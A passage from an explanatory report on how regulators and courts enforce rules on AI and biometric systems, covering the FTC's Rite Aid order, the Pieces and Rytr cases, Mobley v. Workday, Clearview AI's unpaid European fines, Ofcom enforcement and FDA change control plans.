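Within 60 days, Rite Aid also had to identify every third party that received this material, send each one the complaint and the order, tell it to delete the material, and demand written confirmation that it had done so. Government bodies are exempt, so pictures that Rite Aid gave to the police can stay in police files. If a vendor refuses to delete the material, Rite Aid only has to forward the reply to the FTC.

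Further clauses apply to any later use of facial recognition and to other biometric surveillance, such as voice or gait analysis, which the five-year ban does not cover. Before using such a system, Rite Aid must assess the risks in writing and test the system under realistic conditions with people who have consented. The test must measure the error rate and any significant differences by race, sex, age or disability, and Rite Aid must repeat it every year. The company must record whether each match was right and what employees did about it. Each month it must remove pictures that have caused two or more errors. It cannot use the system without sound scientific evidence that the results are likely to be accurate, and it must stop if it cannot promptly eliminate a risk of substantial harm.

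The order gives customers some ways to detect errors themselves. Rite Aid must notify people when it adds them to a watchlist or acts against them because of a match, with exceptions for safety. It must acknowledge a complaint within seven days and answer within another 30. It must also post signs disclosing the system, and it can generally keep biometric data for no more than five years.

To enforce the order, the FTC can demand records and sworn testimony with 14 days' notice, and its staff can pose as customers. The chief executive or another senior officer must certify compliance every year. Every two years, an outside assessor must review the company's information security only, without relying mainly on management's word. Rite Aid itself would test the accuracy of its face matching, so a first-party audit is central to the remedy. The company never had to meet the conditions for bringing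 back facial recognition, because it closed its last stores in October 2025 after a second bankruptcy.

### Deleting a model

Regulators order companies to delete models so that the companies cannot keep benefiting from data they should not have collected or used. The FTC did this in 2019 in its order against Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data. In 2021 the photo-storage company Everalbum agreed to delete face-recognition models it had developed with its users' pictures.

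Face-matching software generally converts each photograph into a list of numbers, called a template, and compares templates. A company that deleted its photographs but kept the templates could therefore go on matching the same people. The Rite Aid order covers both photographs and templates, but it covers a vendor's underlying model only if Rite Aid's images were used to build it. A vendor could still sell other shops a model trained entirely on other data.

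The order relies on a sworn statement to show that the deletion took place. An agency could check further by demanding an inventory of every model, its training data and the location of each copy, then comparing this with storage logs and backups. It could also feed pictures from the old watchlist into any system still running to see whether they set off alerts, though someone would have to keep a sample of the pictures. Statistical tests can suggest whether a model was trained on particular images, but they can be wrong. None of these methods can rule out a hidden copy. The threat of prosecution for perjury gives a company some reason not to keep one, provided that the company is within the agency's legal reach, which has been a difficulty for European authorities that ordered Clearview AI to delete face images.

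### Pieces Technologies and its error rate

Consumer law is easier to enforce against a developer that has made a specific promise. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals software that summarises patients' records and drafts clinical notes. At least four major Texas hospitals were giving the company patient data in real time, according to the Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024). Pieces advertised rates of "critical" and "severe" hallucination, meaning false or misleading output, of less than 0.001 per cent and less than 1 in 100,000, which are the same figure (Troutman Pepper, 2024).

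The attorney general called the claims "likely inaccurate" and said they may have broken the state's law on deceptive trade practices. Such a low error rate is very hard to establish. If reviewers checked 10,000 summaries and found no severe errors, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 30 in 100,000. To support the advertised figure with 95 per cent confidence, they would have to find no severe errors in about 300,000 summaries. They would also need a stable definition of "severe", since a narrower definition lowers the rate without improving the software.

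Under the settlement, Pieces must explain what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. It must also tell customers about known risks and limitations. Pieces paid nothing, although Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, as the National Law Review noted. The company told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and stands by its figure. The agreement lasts five years, but the attorney general can cancel it after one year if the company asks.

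Rite Aid's vendors had promised nothing about accuracy, so regulators could not accuse them of breaking such a promise. Deception law therefore gives cautious developers a reason to publish fewer accuracy figures, which leaves hospitals and shops with less information about how well the systems work.

### The reversal of the Rytr order

An FTC order can end long before its term expires. Rytr sells an AI writing service that once had a feature for producing customer reviews. In 2024 the FTC alleged that the feature's "likely only use" was to help people write fake reviews, and that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of them, according to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*. Rytr settled and agreed not to offer any review-writing service. The order took effect in December 2024 over the dissent of two Republican commissioners.

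One of them, Andrew Ferguson, became chairman the next month. In July 2025 the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". The FTC cancelled the Rytr order on 22 December 2025. Only two of the Commission's five seats were then filled, both by Republicans, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025).

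The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* gives mainly legal reasons. A company can be liable for supplying others with the means to deceive if it provides deceptive marketing material, sells an inherently deceptive product, or knows or should know that a customer will use the product to break the law. The Commission found that the 2024 complaint supported none of these grounds. It also found that the complaint did not adequately allege substantial injury, and pointed out that it identified no published false reviews. Ferguson had argued in his dissent that makers of pencils and typewriters would also be liable under the same theory.

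The point about published reviews is strong, and investigators might have answered it by comparing Rytr's output with reviews on shopping sites. The pencil comparison is weaker, because a pencil does not invent the details of a purchase and its maker has no record of a customer producing thousands of reviews. The FTC argued in its original complaint that a service for generating detailed reviews from minimal input had little or no legitimate use. The new majority answered that an honest customer might want a first draft.

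The Commission cancelled the Rytr order without relying on new facts. The FTC Act lets it set aside an order when it believes the public interest requires it, and Rytr consented. The detailed terms binding Rite Aid are also in a Commission order, attached to the court's, so a later majority could probably revise them in a similar way. The reasoning in Rytr gives the Commission less reason to revise the Rite Aid terms, because the Rite Aid complaint described real injuries and the company's own conduct.

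### The FTC's record in 2026

In January 2026 the head of the FTC's consumer-protection bureau said there was "no appetite for anything AI-related" in its plans for new rules, Data Privacy and Security Insider reported. DiResta (2026), whose law firm represented Rite Aid, writes in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* that the agency has retreated from cases about what AI products can do but still acts over what companies say about them. His examples include an $18 million judgment in a proposed settlement with Air AI over earnings and refund promises, and an order against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text for general use although it had trained the model mainly on academic writing.

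In August the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 over an advertising service called "Active Listening". The firms claimed that the service used AI to target advertisements based on conversations picked up by people's devices. The FTC alleged that the service didn't listen to conversations at all and that the firms were reselling email lists. A case like this is much easier to prove than the Rite Aid case because investigators don't have to study how a model behaves, but it does less to protect people from a product that works badly.

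A policy statement proposed in July extended the idea of deception to model design. Under it, a company could be deceiving users if it steers a model away from accurate answers for reasons it has not clearly disclosed. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reported that this could apply to companies that alter outputs to comply with AI laws in Colorado and other states. A developer could then face federal action for a change it made to satisfy a state regulator.

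In the autumn the FTC again took an interest in safety itself. According to International Business Times' *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), on 14 October it sent each company a demand of more than 50 pages for documents on security failures, privacy, safeguards against harm and marketing. It also planned to make senior executives testify. The demands followed a series of safety incidents and do not establish that either company broke the law. If the FTC brings a case, it could argue that the companies misled customers about the risks, which would fit its recent practice, or that they failed to take reasonable precautions, as it argued against Rite Aid.

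## The Workday lawsuit and the liability of software vendors

The Federal Trade Commission held Rite Aid responsible for its facial recognition and did not sue the vendors. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants are suing Workday, which supplies the hiring software, and none of the employers that rejected them. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has depression and anxiety, filed the case in a federal court in California in February 2023. Almost four years later, no court has decided whether Workday's software discriminates. Judge Rita Lin has ruled that a vendor can be liable in principle and has let applicants join the age claim as a group, subject to a second review of the evidence.

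### What the applicants allege

Workday runs the online application pages of many employers. Its Candidate Skills Match feature compares the skills it extracts from a job posting and an application, then gives the employer a grade such as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Mobley says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday since 2017 and every employer turned him down. Four other applicants over 40 say they submitted hundreds of applications and were nearly always rejected. They allege that the software favours people who resemble an employer's existing staff.

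The plaintiffs claim disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a group whether or not anyone intends it. They have to show a significant disparity, identify the practice they are challenging, and prove that it caused the disparity.

Mobley had no access to the software when he sued. According to Clearinghouse's case history, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the court relied instead on the number of rejections and their timing, since some rejection emails came outside office hours and within an hour of the application. This is suggestive but weak evidence. A midnight rejection shows that a computer sent the email, but the employer may have set it to reject anyone without a particular licence. Long runs of rejections are also fairly common. If applicants each have a 3 per cent chance of getting past the first stage of any application, about one in 21 will fail 100 times in a row. But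 this early in the case, a judge has to assume that the alleged facts are true and ask only whether they make the claim plausible.

### Why a vendor can be an employer's agent

Federal laws against discrimination based on race, age and disability apply to employers, employment agencies and employers' agents. Workday said it was none of these. Lin dismissed the first version of the complaint in January 2024 for lack of supporting facts, and Mobley then added two legal theories to his original one, according to Law and the Workplace (2024). On 12 July 2024, Lin accepted the theory that Workday was the employers' agent.

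Lin reasoned that a company becomes an agent under these laws when an employer delegates to it a traditional employer function, such as rejecting applicants. Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers do this, because its software recommends some candidates and rejects others instead of applying the employer's criteria in a "rote way". Lin contrasted Workday with a spreadsheet vendor, which is not liable if an employer uses the spreadsheet to sort applicants by age and then refuses to interview the older ones, because the employer has made that decision itself. JD Supra's *OFCCP Week In Review* (2024) noted that she also drew no distinction between screening by software and by a person.

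Before an earlier hearing, Lin had asked the parties about a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells software that rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college (quoted in Workforce Bulletin). An employer that used the software without knowing this would not intend to discriminate. If the vendor were not liable either, nobody would be liable for deliberate discrimination. This is a good reason to extend agency liability to software vendors. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal employment discrimination laws, filed a brief supporting this theory of liability.

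Lin rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency. Employment agencies find workers for employers, but Workday allegedly screened people who had already applied. She also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. The ruling did not depend on Mobley's remaining theory, that Workday was an "indirect employer".

### From one applicant to thousands

In May 2025 Lin let Mobley invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) explains that the standard at this stage is low and that the only immediate consequence is a notice to people who may wish to join. The group, called a collective, covers people who applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and whose applications Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened without recommending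 that they be hired. The employer must also have received that result, unless Workday rejected the applicant automatically.

Workday objected that employers had used its platform to reject 1.1 billion applications in that period, so the notice could invite hundreds of millions of people to sue. Lin answered that the conditions would narrow the group, and that the scale of the alleged discrimination was no reason to keep people from hearing about the case.

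In July 2025 Lin extended the collective to applicants screened by HiredScore, AI features from a company Workday had bought. Workday argued that these were a separate product with different algorithms, but Lin left that question for later. In June 2026 she also allowed claims under California's civil rights law to proceed (Morgan, 2026, *Lin lets California FEHA claims proceed in Workday Lawsuit*). Workday, which is based in California, had argued that the state's law did not apply. According to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*, Lin called this position "odd" at a hearing because it seemed to expose the company to the laws of all 50 states instead.

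More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. The plaintiffs also want to represent nationwide classes alleging discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed those classes and asked Judge Lin to break up the age collective, which would leave its members to sue individually. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

| Question | Position in December 2026 |
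|---|---|
| Can a software vendor be an employer's agent under federal discrimination law? | Yes, in the view of one trial judge, if the employer delegated part of its hiring to the vendor |
| Did employers in fact delegate hiring to Workday? | Alleged; Workday denies it |
| Did the software disadvantage applicants by age, race, sex or disability? | Alleged; no finding |
| Can applicants sue as a group? | Provisionally for age; undecided for the nationwide classes |
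| Does Workday owe anyone damages? | No ruling |

### What each party knows about one rejection

Suppose a 57-year-old bookkeeper applies for a job at a hospital through Workday at 9 p.m. and receives a rejection 40 minutes later. The bookkeeper, the hospital and Workday each have only part of the explanation for the rejection.

| Party | What it can see | What it cannot easily see |
|---|---|---|
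| Applicant | The advertisement, her application and the time of the email | Whether an AI feature was on, what grade she got, how other applicants fared |
| Hospital | Its own settings, her grade, whom it interviewed and hired | How the model produces a grade, how older applicants fare at other employers |
| Workday | The model and which customers switched it on | Why the hospital turned her down; its contracts also restrict access to applicants' personal data |

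When Workday's software rejects an applicant for a hospital job, it may have applied the hospital's rule requiring a certificate that she lacked. Or the software may have graded her "low", and the hospital may have set it to reject everyone with that grade. Under the court's July 2024 reasoning, Workday could be liable in the second case but not the first, and the applicant cannot tell which one happened.

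Even if she learned her grade, she could not show bias from it alone. Showing bias requires comparing many applicants, which the vendor is best placed to do. Suppose the software grades 30 per cent of younger applicants "strong" but 24 per cent of older ones. A hospital with 20 applicants in each group would see about six strong grades among younger applicants and five among older ones, a difference that chance could easily produce. With 10,000 applicants in each group, the figures would be about 3,000 and 2,400, and chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

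### Disclosure in court as an audit

In American civil lawsuits, each side can demand documents, data and sworn testimony from the other before trial, a process called discovery. A judge settles disputes over these demands. A job applicant with a plausible claim can therefore obtain evidence that no vendor would give the public, and a company that hides it risks court penalties.

Discovery can also reach data that a vendor's contracts with employers normally bar it from viewing. Workday hosts applicants' records, but its contracts forbid it to look at the confidential details. The court noted in its May 2025 order that these contracts make an exception for court orders. Workday also confirmed that it could see which customers had switched on AI features and, with a customer's consent, could find the grade that Candidate Skills Match gave an applicant. An auditor hired under New York City's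 bias-audit law has no comparable power to demand records.

The case has moved slowly. Mobley needed 17 months to get past Workday's motions to dismiss and another ten to win preliminary certification, and the court did not approve a plan for notifying applicants until December 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday now argues that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data obtained in discovery contains no ages, and gave no opinion on causation. If that is right, then 45 months after Mobley sued, the plaintiffs still lack the basic comparison for their age claim. Lin had suggested using graduation years in place of ages. These would help, though some people graduate late and others leave the date off their applications.

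Delay also makes the evidence harder to interpret. The age claim goes back to 2020, so an expert needs the versions of the software that employers used then. A finding about those versions may not apply to the current one. Courts often let companies keep commercially sensitive evidence confidential, and a settlement could end the case with no public finding about the software.

### Do the customers make the decisions?

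Workday says the plaintiffs are suing "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that because customers choose whether to switch on the features, configure them and decide whom to reject, a court would have to examine job by job whether Workday acted as the employer's agent. The company also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined the age claim. It points out that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers named in the plaintiffs' declarations that had switched on a challenged feature and from the nearly 500 that had not.

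The inference that many rejections point to biased software helped the case survive in 2024. The comparison weakens that inference but does not show that the software is fair. Most applications fail everywhere, so a modest bias could easily go unnoticed in declarations from mostly unsuccessful applicants. Employers that use the features may also differ from those that do not. A better test would compare the grades of older and younger applicants with similar qualifications and check how those grades affected who got an interview.

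In the 2025 order, Lin answered the broader argument by saying that software can take part in a decision without making it alone. If a recruiter has 1,000 applications, has time to read 50, and opens only those the software graded "strong", she makes every rejection herself, but the software has determined which applications she reads. The employer chose to rely on a grading method that the vendor designed.

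Records could settle how much the grades matter. If recruiters read and advance applicants graded "low" about as often as similarly qualified applicants graded "strong", Workday's account is right for those employers. If they hardly ever open a "low" application, it is hard to argue that the customer alone decided. The influence of the grades probably varies between employers, which helps Workday resist a single nationwide case but doesn't excuse it from liability where customers did delegate the work.

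### Three ways to divide responsibility

The simplest approach is to hold only the deployer responsible, as New York City does by requiring employers to commission bias audits. An applicant knows which employer to blame, and the employer can stop using the product. But a fault in the model can affect hundreds of employers and require a separate case against each one.

Treating the vendor as the employer's agent allows courts to hold it liable without releasing the employer from liability. This matters because the vendor can fix the model for every customer. The drawback is that the vendor's liability is hard to predict, because it depends on how each customer uses the product. A vendor might also add a manual approval step that recruiters click through, to make its software look less like a decision-maker.

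California has written the agency approach into its employment rules. Regulations from the state's Civil Rights Council, in force since October 2025, define an agent as someone who performs a traditional employer function on an employer's behalf, and they list screening applicants with an automated system as an example. Employers must keep the data from such systems for four years, which gives an applicant's lawyer records to examine. The rules do not require a bias test, but they give companies some reason to run one, because a court can consider whether a company tested for bias, how good the test was and what the company did about the results.

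The third approach gives developers and deployers separate duties, as EU law does. Colorado adopted it in 2024 with a law that required both to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reported that legislators postponed the law's start from February to June 2026 and that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement in April 2026. The state replaced the law in May 2026, before it took effect.

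The new act, Senate Bill 26-189, starts on 1 January 2027 and relies more on disclosure than on prevention. *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026) describes its terms. A developer must tell deployers about its product's intended uses, known limitations and categories of training data. A deployer must keep records and notify people before using the product for an important decision, such as hiring, so the bookkeeper in the earlier example would learn whether software had graded her. If the outcome is unfavourable, the deployer must explain the decision and the software's role within 30 days, and tell the person how to correct wrong data and request human review.

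When a product contributes to discrimination under existing state law, developer and deployer share liability according to fault. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the product as intended and the product's output materially influenced the decision. A vendor could try to avoid liability by stating that its grades are not meant for rejecting anyone, while designing a screen that encourages recruiters to reject applicants based on them. Dividing fault fairly would again require the settings, grades and outcomes that the Workday plaintiffs have spent years trying to get.

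The act gives applicants no new right to sue. The attorney general enforces it and, until 2030, must give companies 60 days to fix a violation unless it was knowing or repeated. In October 2026, his office was still drafting the detailed rules, including how much influence counts as "material". Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected for the US Chamber of Commerce that the draft went beyond the statute on this point, and asked for at least 12 months to comply. The attorney general has offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", so it is unclear how soon he would act against a company whose software discriminates by accident.

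## Clearview AI and fines that go unpaid

Unlike Workday, which has to defend itself in court in its home state of California, Clearview AI has no office or known assets in the places where it has been fined. It is a New York company that sells face searches to police forces. Between 2022 and 2024, five European data-protection authorities fined it a total of about €100 million and ordered it to stop using face data from people in their countries. None appears to have collected any money or confirmed that Clearview deleted the data.

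### How the face search works

Clearview's software copies photographs of people from public web pages, along with the web address and any caption or profile name. It stores each face as a numerical template, which Clearview calls a vector. When a police officer uploads a picture, such as a still from a security camera, the software looks for similar vectors. The officer gets up to 120 pictures with links to their sources and has to judge whether they show the same person. According to the UK Upper Tribunal's ruling in *ICO v Clearview AI Inc* (2025), the database held over 20 billion images in October 2022 and was growing by an estimated 75 million a day.

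The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Britain kept in nearly identical form after leaving the EU, requires a company to have a recognised legal ground for using personal data. The conditions are stricter for biometric data such as face vectors. The company must also tell people that it holds their data and give them a copy on request.

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) found that Clearview had broken all these rules. The ICO's *Monetary Penalty Notice* (2022) rejected the idea that people accept this use of a photograph by appearing in it publicly, since other people post many of the pictures and account owners may later make their accounts private. Clearview had told the ICO that the law did not apply to it, but had not argued that it complied if the law did apply.

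Other authorities reached similar conclusions. According to a summary from the European Data Protection Board, the Dutch authority found that Clearview had no legal ground for its database and had not answered two requests from people who wanted to see their data. Computer Weekly reported that one woman in France received a reply only after four months and seven letters.

Unlike the case against Rite Aid, none of these findings depended on the software making mistakes. Clearview's algorithm scored over 99 per cent in a US government accuracy test, but the company's collection of faces would be unlawful under the GDPR even if every match were correct.

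### Five decisions and no known payment

| Country | Date | Fine | Order | Payment and deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | February 2022 | €20 million | Delete data on people in Italy | None reported |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.55 million (€9 million) | Delete UK residents' data and stop collecting it | No collection until appeals end; nothing deleted by May 2022 |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | Delete data on people in Greece and stop collecting it | Unpaid in September 2024 |
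| France | October 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in April 2023 | Stop collecting data without a legal ground, and delete it after answering access requests | Unpaid in September 2024; no proof of deletion |
| Netherlands | May 2024 | €30.5 million | Four orders to end the violations, with further penalties of up to €5.1 million | Reportedly unpaid in mid-2025 |

France imposed the extra penalty because Clearview ignored the first decision. According to EDPB's *Facial recognition*, the company had two months to prove that it had complied and sent nothing. Computable's *AP toont tanden in acties tegen Uber en Clearview* (2024) reported that neither France nor Greece had managed to make Clearview pay. The evidence on the Dutch fine is weaker and comes from an auditing firm's blog, BABL AI's *Dutch DPA Fines Clearview AI €30.5 Million for Illegal Data Collection*.

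Clearview did not object to the Dutch decision, so it lost its right to appeal. Its chief legal officer called the decision "unlawful, devoid of due process and is unenforceable", according to Claims Journal's *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog* (2024). He may well be right that it is unenforceable, because American courts generally refuse to enforce another country's fines. An authority that finds no assets in Europe therefore has no obvious way to collect.

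Distance also made it harder to set the fine. The maximum fine in Britain is £17.5 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Clearview refused to disclose its turnover, so the ICO chose a figure just below the middle of the available range.

### Whether British law reaches Clearview

The GDPR covers a company based outside the EU if its use of data is "related to" monitoring the behaviour of people in the EU. The UK GDPR has the same rule for people in the UK. The ICO argued that police monitor behaviour when they use Clearview's results to learn where a suspect has been or who they know. Clearview's work was related to this monitoring because the company had built the database for these searches.

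Clearview replied that any monitoring was done by its customers. It had given British police forces free trials, in which users ran 721 searches, but the trials ended in March 2020. When the ICO fined Clearview, its customers were in the United States and other countries such as Brazil and Mexico. Clearview argued that British law should not regulate its work for foreign governments' policing and national security.

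In October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against the ICO, accepted the ICO's argument about monitoring but ruled for Clearview because its customers were foreign police. It held that foreign policing, and Clearview's part in it, fell outside the GDPR's subject matter, so the ICO had no power to issue the fine or the order.

The Upper Tribunal reversed this decision on 6 October 2025. It held that the GDPR's exclusion covers only activities that EU member states have kept under their own control, and does not extend to a private company just because its work overlaps with that of a foreign police force. It also held that a company can monitor people without any employee watching them, if its software collects and sorts their data so that someone can profile them later, which is a broader view of monitoring than the earlier decision took.

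This reading seems better because, if only the party doing the monitoring had to obey the law, a company could avoid it by collecting the data itself and leaving a customer abroad to search it. Clearview has a more serious point about foreign police, since a deletion order from London could prevent a detective in Brazil from identifying a British suspect. But the order would bind a private company that gathered the pictures on its own initiative, not the detective.

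Clearview obtained permission to appeal in December 2025, and the Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) describes the arguments as presented in a submission by Privacy International, a campaign group supporting the ICO. The group argues that Clearview must lose if the judges find that the company itself monitors behaviour. Otherwise, they have to decide whether its work is related to its customers' monitoring and, if so, whether serving foreign governments exempts it.

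The court does not appear to have given judgment by early December 2026. Even if the ICO wins, the case goes back to the First-tier Tribunal, which has yet to consider Clearview's challenge to the ICO's findings of breach and the fine. More than four years after the penalty notice, the courts have considered only whether the ICO had the power to issue it.

### Why the faces are hard to delete

Clearview would have to identify UK residents in its database before it could delete their images, but the database does not record where people live. In July 2020 it told the ICO that it could not say how many images of UK residents it held. Some photographs contain the coordinates of where they were taken, but social networks usually remove these. Clearview searched 3 billion of its images in January 2022 and estimated that 2 per cent had coordinates.

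If 200 million of the 20 billion images show UK residents and 2 per cent of those have coordinates, a filter based on location could find at most 4 million of them. It would also wrongly delete photos of an American tourist taken in London and keep photos of a Londoner taken in Spain.

Captions, profile text and web addresses would help Clearview find more pictures of UK residents. Once it knows that one picture shows a UK resident, it can also use face vectors to look for other pictures of the same face. But to find all UK residents this way, the company would have to work out where billions of people live, which would be a greater intrusion than the one the ICO wants to end.

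Residents could identify themselves instead. Clearview once let people in the UK send it a photograph and ask it to exclude their pictures from searches, but it withdrew the option. Such a scheme helps only those who have heard of Clearview and trust it with another picture. The company would also have to keep a vector of each person's face to recognise and reject new pictures of them, so it would still hold biometric data about everyone who had opted out.

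The ICO would then have to check the result. It could ask 1,000 randomly chosen residents for permission to search for their faces. If the searches found nobody, the share of residents who could still be found would probably be below 0.3 per cent, or about 200,000 people. But the searches would also find nobody if Clearview had merely hidden the pictures from search results instead of deleting them. To tell the difference, inspectors would need access to the stored files and backups, and Clearview keeps its files outside the UK. Inspectors would need the same kind of access to confirm the deletions ordered in the Rite Aid case.

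The surest way to comply would be to delete every picture unless Clearview can show that the person in it lives elsewhere, which might mean deleting most of the database. The company has argued that a deletion order could end its business, according to *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026). That is a reason for a court to examine closely whether the order is proportionate, but a weaker reason to excuse the company altogether, because Clearview chose to collect pictures of people without regard to where they lived.

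### What changed Clearview's conduct

Clearview has made more concessions in Illinois than in Europe. The state's biometric privacy law lets people sue a company that takes their face data without consent for $1,000 to $5,000 per violation. After a settlement in May 2022, Clearview blocked searches of photographs with Illinois coordinates and stopped making vectors from pictures linked to the state, such as those with "Chicago" in the web address. These filters have the weaknesses described above, but they show that the company can restrict its database by place when it has a reason to. The settlement also barred Clearview from selling its main database to most private customers across the United States.

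In June 2024 Clearview agreed to settle a separate class action without admitting liability. Claims Journal valued the settlement at over $50 million. Clearview had too little cash to pay that, so it offered the class a 23 per cent stake in the company, which produces money mainly if Clearview is sold or lists its shares. The European authorities might therefore have struggled to collect their fines in full even with the help of American courts. The class settlement did not require Clearview to stop collecting images of faces, and neither settlement ended its main business of selling searches to police.

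Some Europeans want to hold the people who run Clearview personally responsible. In September 2024 the chairman of the Dutch authority, Aleid Wolfsen, said it would examine whether it could fine the company's directors for directing the violations. The authority has announced no result. In October 2025 noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. If convicted, the managers could face prison, and travel to Europe could become risky for them, but no charges appear to have followed. Both efforts could put pressure on Clearview's leaders even though the company has nothing in Europe to seize, but neither has visibly changed what it does so far.

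Authorities can also act against customers in their jurisdiction. Wolfsen warned that Dutch organisations using Clearview could expect heavy fines, according to Security Management's *AP beboet gezichtsherkenningdienst Clearview voor 30,5 miljoen om illegale fotodatabase*. Such action can keep a country's police from using the product, but it does not stop police elsewhere from searching the faces of that country's residents. Clearview's withdrawal from Britain did not stop such searches either, and the fine cannot have caused the withdrawal, because the trials had ended two years earlier.

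### Ofcom's unpaid fines

Unpaid fines are a common problem, and Clearview is an extreme case. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act, which requires websites and apps to protect users from illegal content and children from harmful content. In a letter of 6 October, its head of online safety told a House of Lords committee that Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, totalling over £7 million (Griffiths, 2026, *Online Safety Act*). Two providers had paid a total of £135,000, less than 2 per cent of the amount owed. These figures cover all fines under the Act, most of which have nothing to do with AI.

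If a company has assets in the UK, Ofcom can get a court judgment and send bailiffs to seize them. If it has none there, Ofcom often has to hire specialists abroad to trace the company's assets and owners, and hope that a foreign court will recognise the British judgment. Griffiths writes that some providers have deliberately incorporated in places where company registers reveal little.

Ofcom's early cases mostly involved small overseas services. It expects larger firms to be more likely to pay, though they may still take years. Ireland's data-protection authority, which oversees Google, Meta and TikTok, has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines and received barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). These companies have plenty of assets in Ireland, but a court must confirm each fine before it is due, and appeals delay the confirmation.

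When a provider keeps breaking the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can ask a court for "business disruption measures". The court can order payment and advertising firms to stop serving the site, or internet providers to block access to it from the UK. Ofcom cannot use these measures just because a fine is unpaid. A site that has been fined can therefore shut out British visitors and not pay, without risking a block.

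Griffiths suggested several changes:

- Let Ofcom seek an order against a site that has stopped breaking the rules, for instance by shutting out UK users, but could easily reopen to them.
- Let it seek an order solely because a provider has not paid a fine.
- Make urgent interim orders easier to get. Ofcom now has to show that a breach is likely, which takes almost as much evidence as a full order. It would instead need grounds to suspect one and a risk of serious harm.
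- Confirm that an order can extend to copies of a blocked site without a new court hearing.
- Consider letting Ofcom itself require a provider to take temporary action in urgent cases, with limits and safeguards.

Blocking can affect the wrong sites. In 2022, Austrian internet providers carrying out a copyright order blocked addresses belonging to Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, and cut off many unrelated sites. Blocks are also easy to get around with a virtual private network, which makes a user appear to be in another country. Blocking a whole service also takes lawful speech away from its users, a loss that is easier to justify when the service is exposing children to harm than when its owner owes money. The proposals for quicker orders would add to the risk of error, because a site could lose its British audience before anyone had established a breach.

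Blocking sites for non-payment would put the most pressure on companies that want British users, and little on those that have already shut them out for good. Clearview no longer allows access from British internet addresses, and its customers search British faces from abroad, so it would not be affected even if the ICO had a similar power.

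## Medical AI in the United States and changes approved in advance

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices companies may sell in the United States, including software that reads scans or warns that a patient is deteriorating. Unlike the authorities that pursued Clearview, it can refuse a faulty product before anyone uses it. But it reviews one version of the software, and the developer may retrain the model a few months later. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve some of these changes in advance, under a "predetermined change control plan".

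### When a change needs a new submission

A retrained model may find more tumours overall but miss more tumours of a rare type, or do worse on images from an older scanner. The FDA cannot detect these problems from its review of the old version.

Nearly all AI devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, according to *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025). The developer has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, known as the predicate, but does not have to run a prospective trial on patients.

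After clearance, the developer needs a new submission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and for any major change in what the device is for. The rule is stricter for the riskiest devices, which need a fuller approval. The developer initially judges whether a change requires a new submission. If it thinks a change to a cleared device does not, it records the change in its own files and releases it.

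Repeated reviews take time, so a developer may prefer to leave an outdated model in use. The surgeons' society SAGES warns in *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* that without change control plans, regulatory bottlenecks could keep useful improvements from patients.

### What a plan contains

Under the U.S. Code's *Predetermined change control plans for devices*, the FDA may clear a plan only if the device is safe and effective without the planned changes and would remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. A developer therefore cannot get clearance for a weak product by promising to improve it later. The FDA gives the details in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which it reissued in August 2025. This guidance is not binding, but a developer must follow a plan once the FDA has authorised it.

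A plan has three parts. The first, the description of modifications, lists each planned change and the reason for it. It also states how often updates will come, whether they will install automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

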